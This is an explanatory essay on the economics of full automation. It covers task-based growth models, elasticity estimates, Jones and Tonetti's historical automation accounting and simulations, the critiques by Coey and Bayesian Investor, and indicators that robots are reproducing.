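When the economy can also build more machines, those machines do more work, which produces more data. The data improve the machines and let them do more tasks, and the extra output pays for still more machines. Farboodi and colleagues find that growth then becomes hyperbolic, even if tasks are strong complements, additional data help less and less, and capital wears out quickly. Wages stagnate in the long run.

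This result is consistent with the ceiling because machines in this model can eventually do every task. People do a task only until more data make machines good enough at it to be worth the cost. If even a small fixed share of essential tasks always needed people, however much data accumulated, the ceiling would return. The model therefore shows that complementary tasks alone don't prevent explosive growth, but it assumes that data can eventually teach machines every task.

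Easy substitution between tasks can, unexpectedly, preserve work for people. When tasks are gross complements, the economy still needs the ones with little data, so machines keep doing some of them and learning. If tasks are close enough substitutes, production can instead concentrate on those that already have plenty of data. Machines then never learn the others, so people keep doing them and wages grow without limit. But if data from each task help with others, so that a chain of related tasks connects the whole economy, machines eventually take over every task.

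### Work that growth doesn't depend on

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, questions whether the work people keep has to be a weak link. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the ability to do all economically valuable work with computing power. He divides work into bottleneck work, which is essential for continued growth, and supplementary work, which isn't. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people.

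Output then becomes the sum of what computers and people contribute, as in Y = AK + BL. Computing power determines how fast output grows, and the labor share falls to zero. Wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. If that computing power were worth $5,000 a year, a worker would earn about $5,000, even in a job that no machine ever took over.

Restrepo suggests that machines may never take over many of today's jobs, because economic growth doesn't depend on those jobs (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Computing power might instead go to problems such as reducing existential risks.

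This is a strong answer to anyone who expects slow growth just because people will keep doing many jobs. People could go on performing plays or running small shops without limiting how many power plants machines build. But it doesn't answer someone who thinks machines will never be able to do some essential task, because Restrepo's definition of AGI rules that out. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praise him for defining AGI in economic terms, which makes the argument easier to examine. It also means most of the conclusion follows from the definition.

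### Ways around a bottleneck

Even if machines can't do a task the way people do, companies may be able to eliminate it. Dockworkers once packed ships by hand with sacks, barrels and crates. Shipping companies then put the goods into standard containers that cranes could lift, which eliminated most of the packing on board without machines having to do it.

Redesigning the product can have the same effect. Sewing is hard for machines because cloth bends and slips, but some knitting machines make an entire sweater in one piece, so it needs no sewing. In the task model, changes like these lower h even if machines' abilities stay the same. If containers, one-piece garments and similar changes removed half of the human tasks, the ceiling would rise fourfold.

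A list of tasks that machines can't do today overstates how much human work an automated economy would need. Companies designed their current products and procedures around human workers, and they would have strong reasons to change them if people became the only bottleneck. But redesign takes time, and it works badly when customers are paying for the human task itself, as they are when they pay to hear musicians play live.

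Growth can also concentrate in goods that machines can make without people. Machines could produce far more houses, vehicles and energy even if the number of concerts stayed the same. As in the earlier model where machines only had to make machines, capital can grow quickly while consumer services still depend on people. Whether this counts as fast growth of the whole economy depends on how willing people are to accept more goods in place of more services.

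### Work that may stay human

Trammell and Korinek list services where people may remain in demand after full automation because customers care that a person provides them. These include childcare, sports, the arts, religious services and deciding what values AI should follow. They compare this demand to the demand for horses and sailboats, which machines have replaced in most of their former uses. Spending on horses and sailboats is now a tiny share of the economy, but the total amount has not fallen toward zero.

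People still use sailboats, but this doesn't slow down cargo shipping because cargo ships no longer need sails. This suggests that human services such as concerts and sports could also survive without limiting growth, since producing other things doesn't require them. Human oversight of AI is different because a rule that people must approve every important decision would make the production of everything else depend on them again.

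Law could have the same effect. Korinek and Suh expect that societies might keep priests, judges and lawmakers human even after machines can do the work. They suggest this could end if AI judges became so much fairer than human ones that people found it hard to defend the old system, or if robots became hard to tell apart from people.

Keeping work human can also greatly reduce output. In one simulation, a government slows automation so that wages grow as fast as possible. This hardly affects output at first, but eventually the economy loses almost everything that full automation would have added. Binder's argument about competition between countries implies that governments would then face growing pressure to relax such rules. A country might still keep them if most voters lived on wages.

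New tasks could also keep people busy. A century ago, nobody worked as a web developer or data scientist. If new tasks for people appear as fast as machines take over old ones, the share left to people never shrinks and growth can stay steady, which is how Acemoglu and Restrepo explain the past. Trammell and Korinek warn that full automation may therefore be further away than forecasts based on today's official lists of tasks suggest.

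This process has a limit if machines can eventually match every basic human ability. Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs mostly recombine old abilities. Writing instructions for an AI system, for example, involves deciding what one wants, reading the result and judging whether it is good enough, all of which people could do long before such systems existed. A machine with the same abilities could do the new job from the start. New tasks will therefore probably delay full automation without preventing it. The exception is new tasks that customers value because a person does them.

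### Why GDP can grow more slowly than physical output

Human services affect measured growth even when they don't slow down machines. Real GDP growth is roughly the average growth in the quantity of each good, weighted by how much people spend on it. If fast-growing goods become cheap and people spend less of their income on them, as Aghion and colleagues suggest has happened with farm products, their growth adds less to GDP growth.

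Suppose machine-made goods start with 90 percent of spending, and their quantity grows by 30 percent a year. The rest goes to services that only people can provide, and the quantity of these stays constant. With an elasticity of 0.5 between the two, the next 20 years look like this:

| Year | Quantity of machine-made goods | Their share of spending | GDP growth | Real GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 90% | 27% | 1 |
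| 5 | 4.5 | 67% | 20% | 3.3 |
| 10 | 20 | 31% | 9% | 6.9 |
| 15 | 90 | 9% | 2.7% | 9.1 |
| 20 | 403 | 2% | 0.7% | 9.8 |

Factory output keeps growing 30 percent a year, but GDP growth falls below 1 percent. People have so many goods that they spend nearly all of their income on services performed by people, and adding machines doesn't increase the supply of those services.

Measured growth in the same goods and services depends heavily on which prices are used to value them. At the prices of year 0, total output grows 363-fold over the 20 years. At the prices of year 20, when machine-made goods are almost free, it grows by about 2 percent. The table's tenfold rise comes from updating the prices continuously, which is close to how statistical agencies calculate GDP.

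GDP growth would fall less if people kept investing. If a quarter of all spending always went to machines, and their quantity grew by 30 percent a year, investment alone would add 7.5 percentage points to GDP growth. But this again depends on whether anyone would want what the machines make.

The elasticity between goods and services again determines the outcome. At an elasticity of one, machine-made goods keep their 90 percent share of spending and GDP grows by 27 percent a year indefinitely. Above one, their share rises and GDP growth approaches 30 percent a year. Restrepo's model resembles this second case, since human work becomes a negligible part of GDP. Economists can estimate such elasticities from past data. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a model with weak links to work out how much past growth came from automation.

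A forecast of explosive growth therefore has to specify whether it means physical output or GDP. Physical output is the better measure of how much energy and land an economy uses, while GDP better reflects how much people value the additional output. In the table, a forecast of 30 percent growth in factory production and a forecast that GDP growth would fall below 1 percent would both be right.

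## Checking the substitution assumption against data

Published estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor are almost always below one, so machines and workers are gross complements at present. Gechert and colleagues (2022) combined earlier studies in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* and argued for an average of 0.3. At that value, a 10 percent rise in relative wages leads firms to use about 3 percent more machines per worker. Gechert and colleagues stress that results vary with the method and with publication bias, the tendency of some results to reach print more easily than others.

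Young (2025) estimated a production function with capital, labor and purchased materials from official accounts of American industries, and found an elasticity of about 0.4 to 0.5. Jones and Tonetti also cite estimates of 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval (2021). In the first section's worked example, unlimited capital could raise output from $100,000 per worker to at most $119,000 if the elasticity is 0.3, and $258,000 if it is 0.7. But none of these values allows capital alone to sustain growth.

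Piketty and Zucman (2014) argue that capital and labor are already gross substitutes. Trammell and Korinek call this claim controversial, partly because if it were true, growth should be accelerating while the labor share falls. The American labor share has fallen, but growth has not accelerated.

### Why old machines are a poor guide to robots

These estimates come from firms that chose among the machines available at the time. A bakery's response to cheaper ovens can't show how it would respond to a robot that could do the baker's job, because no bakery in the data could buy one.

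In the task model, the elasticity for the whole economy is low because machines can't do every task and the tasks complement each other. If machines could do all the remaining tasks, the elasticity would become infinite, even if it had been 0.3 for a century. An estimate of 0.3 is therefore compatible with either slow or explosive growth later.

The estimates are still good evidence about the present. If machines could already replace most workers at a reasonable price, firms would buy far more machines when wages rose. The estimates also help show how much the remaining human tasks hold back output. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks can't be higher than the elasticity between capital and labor, because firms facing higher wages can also give machines new tasks.

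Young's data contain a sign that this has been happening. He found that the effective productivity of capital has been falling. Jones and Tonetti get the same result for American private business, where it fell by 1.0 percent a year from 1950 to 2023 while the effective productivity of labor rose by 2.3 percent a year. In the task model, automation lowers the effective productivity of capital by spreading machines over more tasks, so it can fall even while computers improve enormously, as they did in those years.

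### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for signs that information technology was about to cause explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek summarize four of his findings:

| Possible sign | Why easy substitution would cause it | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity above one | Machines can make up for scarce workers | Capital and labor are still gross complements |
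| Rising growth rate | The number of workers no longer limits output | Growth is not rising |
| Computers become a much larger share of capital | Investors buy the machines that replace workers | No very rapid increase |
| Rising capital share of income | Plentiful machines earn more in total, even as they get cheaper | Only modest increases, which other causes easily explain |

Trammell and Korinek report that one of them has extended the analysis to 2025, in work still in progress, and reached the same conclusions. He also examined the supply chains for robots and computer equipment, because machines that make machines could start explosive growth while people still did most other work. He found little evidence of this either.

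More recent income data support the same conclusion. According to Jones and Tonetti, computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Firms use vastly more computing power than in 2000, but its price has fallen faster than its use has grown, as one would expect with gross complements.

The capital share looks more like an early sign of substitution. In Jones and Tonetti's data, it rose from 33 percent in 2000 to 42 percent in 2023. But the additional income can't have gone directly to computers, since their own share fell. The labor share has also fallen more slowly than the robot models predict, by about a fifth of a percentage point a year between 1960 and mid-2026. In the model economy with $30,000 robots, it would eventually halve every four and a half years.

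These tests can detect an explosion once it has begun, but they give little warning beforehand, because a new kind of machine starts out as a tiny part of the economy. If machines that earn 1 percent of income double in number within a year, they add only about one percentage point to growth.

### How Jones and Tonetti date automation

Jones and Tonetti wanted to know how much automation contributed to past growth. They start from total factor productivity, the part of output growth that additional capital and labor don't explain. It grew by 1.2 percent a year in American private business from 1950 to 2023. They divide it as follows:

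productivity growth = baseline + capital share × machines' lead

The baseline is how fast people get better at their tasks, plus improvements not tied to particular tasks. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. To separate the two, Jones and Tonetti need to know how quickly machines took over tasks.

No statistical agency collects data on the share of tasks done by machines, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI tool from OpenAI that searches for sources and writes reports. They told it to list tasks that each industry needed throughout the period and that people could in principle do. It then estimated, decade by decade, how much of each task machines did. On average, machines did 33 percent of tasks in private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year, machines took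 over about 1.7 percent of the tasks people still did.

With an elasticity of 0.3, machines taking over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks raises the effective productivity of labor by 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4 percent. That is slightly more than the observed growth of 2.3 percent, which leaves baseline growth of −0.1 percent. The machines' lead therefore has to explain all the productivity growth. With an average capital share of 35 percent, that lead comes to 3.6 percentage points a year.

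In the five industries Jones and Tonetti study separately, the lead ranges from 3.2 points in agriculture to 9.5 in computers and electronics. They find it plausible that people have improved so little, since a college graduate today is probably not much better at writing essays without a computer than one in 1950 was. The official productivity data also exclude the effect of better education.

These are limits rather than exact values. They hold if machines next take over tasks that use at least as much labor as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as difficult mathematics, is often easy for machines, and vice versa. If firms instead automated the tasks that needed the least labor, the machines' lead could be smaller.

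### Growth without new automation

Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had taken over no more tasks after 1950, but machines and people had still improved as fast as they actually did. At least 87 percent of productivity growth would have disappeared. The improved machines make their old tasks very cheap, so the capital share falls to almost zero and further improvement in machines hardly matters.

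Automation contributed nothing if we count only what a firm saves at the moment it switches a task from a worker to a machine, because firms switch when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker. The 87 percent figure includes all the gains that come later, as the machine keeps improving. It also depends on the assumption that inventors would have improved machines just as fast if machines had fewer uses, which Jones and Tonetti acknowledge may be wrong.

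The results for private business change a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Baseline, at most | Machines' lead, at least | Productivity growth lost, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of 0.1 | 0.4% | 2.2 points | 57% |
| Elasticity of 0.3 | −0.1% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| Elasticity of 0.5 | −0.9% | 6.2 points | 134% |
| Elasticity of 0.3, half the automation rate | 1.1% | 0.1 points | not reported |

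A loss above 100 percent means that productivity would have fallen. The last row is the most worrying because, if Deep Research overstated the speed of automation by a factor of two, the method no longer shows that machines improved much faster than people. By the same formula, the guaranteed loss of growth would then be only a few percent.

An error of that size is possible because the estimates depend on an AI system's judgment of, for example, how far machines had taken over car assembly in 1957. The printed instructions for the car industry also include a question about what fraction of farms had automated each task, apparently left over from the agricultural version. Jones and Tonetti plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to measure the uncertainty.

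These estimates have already changed. The Jones and Tonetti abstract from February 2026 put the machines' lead at 5 points or more, and a summary of their talk that month, Balsinde (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, attributed around half of past growth to automation. The figures above come from the March 29 version, which carries a warning that they may change. The broad finding that growth needed machines to keep taking over new tasks is more believable than the exact figure of 87 percent.

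### Two simulations of the future

To model the future, Jones and Tonetti add research. Part of output pays for research, new ideas improve machines much more than people, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They set λ/β to the earlier estimate of one third, the investment rate to 20 percent, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks to 0.3.

In one simulation, AI continues the historical pattern of private business, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would be if growth had stayed constant.

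In the other scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, with a lead of 9.5 points. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060 if machines can eventually do everything. If people always have to do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls back toward the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 percent a year.

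In the slower simulation, whether machines ever do the last few tasks makes no visible difference for about 75 years, because people still do many other tasks during that time.

Growth eventually explodes if a number measuring how strongly new ideas lead to further ideas is above 1. This number is 0.95 in the slower simulation and 2.06 in the faster one. At 0.95, with the population growing by 1 percent a year and the human share of tasks shrinking toward zero, growth would eventually reach 19 percent a year. At 0.90 it would reach 9 percent, and at 0.97 it would reach 32 percent. According to an approximate formula in the paper, the number would rise from 0.95 to 1 if machines took over 1.75 percent of the remaining tasks each year instead of 1.7 percent, with the other values unchanged. The slower simulation is therefore evidence for a long delay, but very weak evidence that growth will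 stay low forever.

The faster simulation's results vary between versions. In Jones's May 2026 presentation, which calls it "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 instead of just under 10. The slower simulation's results vary less. Its income gain by 2060 was 19 percent in Jones's February slides, 13 percent in the March paper and 15 percent in the May slides.

### What would make the slow path faster

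In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) thinks that the model is a reasonable way to measure past automation, but that it is unlikely to change the minds of people who expect AI to bring rapid growth. He responds to an earlier version of the March paper, but most of his points still apply.

One limitation of the model is that it has a single stock of ideas, which improves machines at all tasks together. A task that holds back the whole economy would be extremely profitable to automate, so companies would concentrate their research on it. The model omits this targeted research, which is a serious problem because the timing of the explosion depends on how long the last tasks take to automate. But such research might not succeed, and some tasks may still be done by people because decades of well-funded research failed to automate them.

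Coey also points out that the model doesn't distinguish ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent AI systems that improve AI in particular. AI might also make research more productive by helping scientists find and combine earlier work, in which case the values Jones and Tonetti take from past research would be too pessimistic.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose number grows with investment. This alone would change less than it seems to, since the model already treats any machine that does a person's task as capital. Digital workers would speed up growth only if they could do tasks that earlier machines couldn't. His suggestion that people and machines might do difficult tasks together could matter more. If AI made people 3 percent better each year at the work they keep, the permanent weak links in the simulation would eventually limit growth to about 3 percent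 instead of 0.5 percent. Coey acknowledges that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

The Bayesian Investor blogger expects robots to do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. He argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they had learned in one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect. He attributes the slow growth in their paper almost entirely to its low elasticity of substitution, which he gives as 0.2 in a later version.

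That can't be the whole explanation, because both of the March simulations use an elasticity of 0.3 and only one of them is slow. The speed at which machines take over tasks makes a very large difference. If machines are plentiful and people now do 19 percent of tasks, an elasticity of 0.3 gives:

| Remaining tasks that machines take over each year | Growth of the ceiling on output | Years until people do 1% of tasks |
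|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (private business since 1950) | 2.4% | 173 |
| 4.2% (computer industry) | 6% | 70 |
| 10% | 14% | 29 |
| 21% | 30% | 14 |

For growth to reach 30 percent, machines would have to take over the remaining tasks about 12 times as fast as they have since 1950, and investment would have to keep up. That could easily happen if general-purpose robots arrive around 2030. The elasticity between human tasks would then stop mattering once humans had no essential tasks left. Bayesian Investor expects limits such as energy to constrain growth after that. The elasticity between energy and machines would matter in the same way.

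The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether automating the last tasks will take decades or years. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people will likely still do for several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and helping a dementia patient through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires. He accepts that people may keep providing care and playing sports but doubts that growth depends on either, which is close to Restrepo's argument about supplementary work.

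Jones's main answer is that new technologies have historically changed the economy slowly. Electricity and computers each took about 50 years to do so, and self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the American military's research agency, held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles. He also notes that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals in 2016 to stop training radiologists, yet there are now more radiologists and they earn more, because they do much more than read scans. Jones and Tonetti regard their two simulations as extremes and expect reality to be a mix of the two.

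Self-driving cars show how long it can take to automate the last part of a physical task, but they are a weaker guide to robots that can apply the same skills to many jobs. If one system can learn to wire houses, repair machines and load trucks, each job won't need its own 20 years of development, though nobody yet knows how far such skills transfer.

### Progress on computers and in the physical world

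Evidence of rapid progress comes mostly from computer-based work. METR tracks the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. Trammell and Korinek cite METR's finding that this length doubled about every seven months. In its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

The effects on measured productivity have been much smaller. Trammell and Korinek cite Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), who found that language models had so far delivered only modest improvements. Over the next decade, Acemoglu (2024) expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Aghion and Bunel (2024) estimate 0.7 after questioning some of his choices.

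Even complete success with computer-based work might not cause explosive growth directly. If tasks that earn a share s of income became free and unlimited, and e is the elasticity between tasks, output would be multiplied by

(1/(1 − s))^(e/(1 − e))

Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work earns a third of income. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.3, making this work free raises output by 18 percent. At 0.5 the gain is 50 percent, and at 0.75 output more than triples. Jones gives a gain of 19 percent in a newer article, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published the article. In that article, cognitive work makes up half of the economy's inputs. With that share, the formula gives a 19 percent gain only if the elasticity is about 0.2. At 0.3 the gain would be 35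 percent, and at 0.5 output would double.

The formula also leaves the rest of the economy unchanged, as if the people who used to do cognitive work stopped working. If they moved to the remaining human tasks and were as productive as the people already doing them, the gain would rise from 18 percent to about 48 percent, still a one-time increase. Larger effects would have to come through research, for instance if AI systems designed robots that could do the physical work.

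Bayesian Investor argues that the trend in computer-based tasks will carry over to physical ones. He thinks robot software now mainly needs more computing power and data, and that ordinary hardware engineering is the main constraint. He cites two projects in which better software made robots more dexterous, but they don't show that progress will be as fast as in computer-based tasks. Trammell and Korinek note that AI has matched people mainly where developers had plenty of public data or could generate their own. People still need far less data than AI does to learn a skill. If the gap is a factor of 10,000 and the data AI needs keeps halving each year, closing it would take about 13 years. The gap probably matters more for robots, which have no equivalent of the internet's text to learn from.

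The number of robots in the world is growing quickly, but not explosively. Forethought reported that it doubles every six years, which is 12 percent growth a year.

Prices look more favorable. In the earlier robot-price table, explosive growth required a robot to cost about $16,000 per worker replaced. By Binder's figures, about $3,300 of this would pay for computing, and a robot could work four times as many hours as a person, so its body could cost about $50,000. Most humanoids still cost several times that, but Unitree's costs around $13,500.

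The cheapest humanoids have not started replacing workers everywhere, so price is not the only obstacle. A robot's price has to be measured against how much of a person's work it does. A $13,500 robot that worked around the clock at a hundredth of human speed would cost about $340,000 per worker replaced, which is above the $248,000 limit for endless growth in the same table. A robot that can't finish the job doesn't replace a worker at any price, so falling humanoid prices are weak evidence of substitution unless buyers also use the robots to do whole jobs.

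### Signs that robots can reproduce

Robots reproduce in the economic sense when they and other machines can make more robots with very little human work. People could still do most other jobs, so the first signs of this would appear in the industries that make machines and in the mines, power plants and parts makers that supply them.

One such sign would be a labor share falling toward zero in these industries. In Jones and Tonetti's data, workers still received 54 percent of the income in computers and electronics in 2017, and 48 percent in motor vehicles. Both industries had automated more tasks than the average business, but neither was close to running without people.

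The labor share can also fall when machines aren't replacing human work. If a shortage doubles the price of chips while wages stay the same, the labor share falls even though each chip takes as much work to make as before. Counting the hours of human work needed to make each machine avoids this problem. The count has to include suppliers' workers, because a robot factory with no workers may still depend on thousands of people who make its motors and mine its copper.

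Robot prices should also stop rising with wages. If half the cost of a robot is ultimately wages, a 2 percent rise in wages raises its price by 1 percent. In the earlier example, a $1.2 million robot would become worth building after 35 years if its price stayed constant, but after about 70 years if half its cost were wages. When robots do nearly all the work of making robots, higher wages hardly affect their price.

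If the substitution assumption held, output would no longer depend on hiring, so machine makers and their suppliers could double production repeatedly with the same number of workers. Repeated doublings would be much better evidence than a single one, which could come from using idle factories or from one improvement in design.

If robots can substitute for workers as the models assume, the return on investment should stay high no matter how many machines companies add, instead of falling as it normally does. The share of income that goes to computers and robots should also rise even as their prices fall, but computers' share has fallen since 2000. Heavy spending on new equipment doesn't show that the assumption holds, because investors may be wrong about what the equipment will earn.

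Economy-wide growth would be a late sign that robots are substituting for workers, because machinery is only 1.1 percent of American output. Even if machinery output grew by 30 percent a year, it would at first add about a third of a percentage point to growth. Industry statistics could show the change years earlier, since Binder expects even a fully automated economy to need four to five years for its first doubling.
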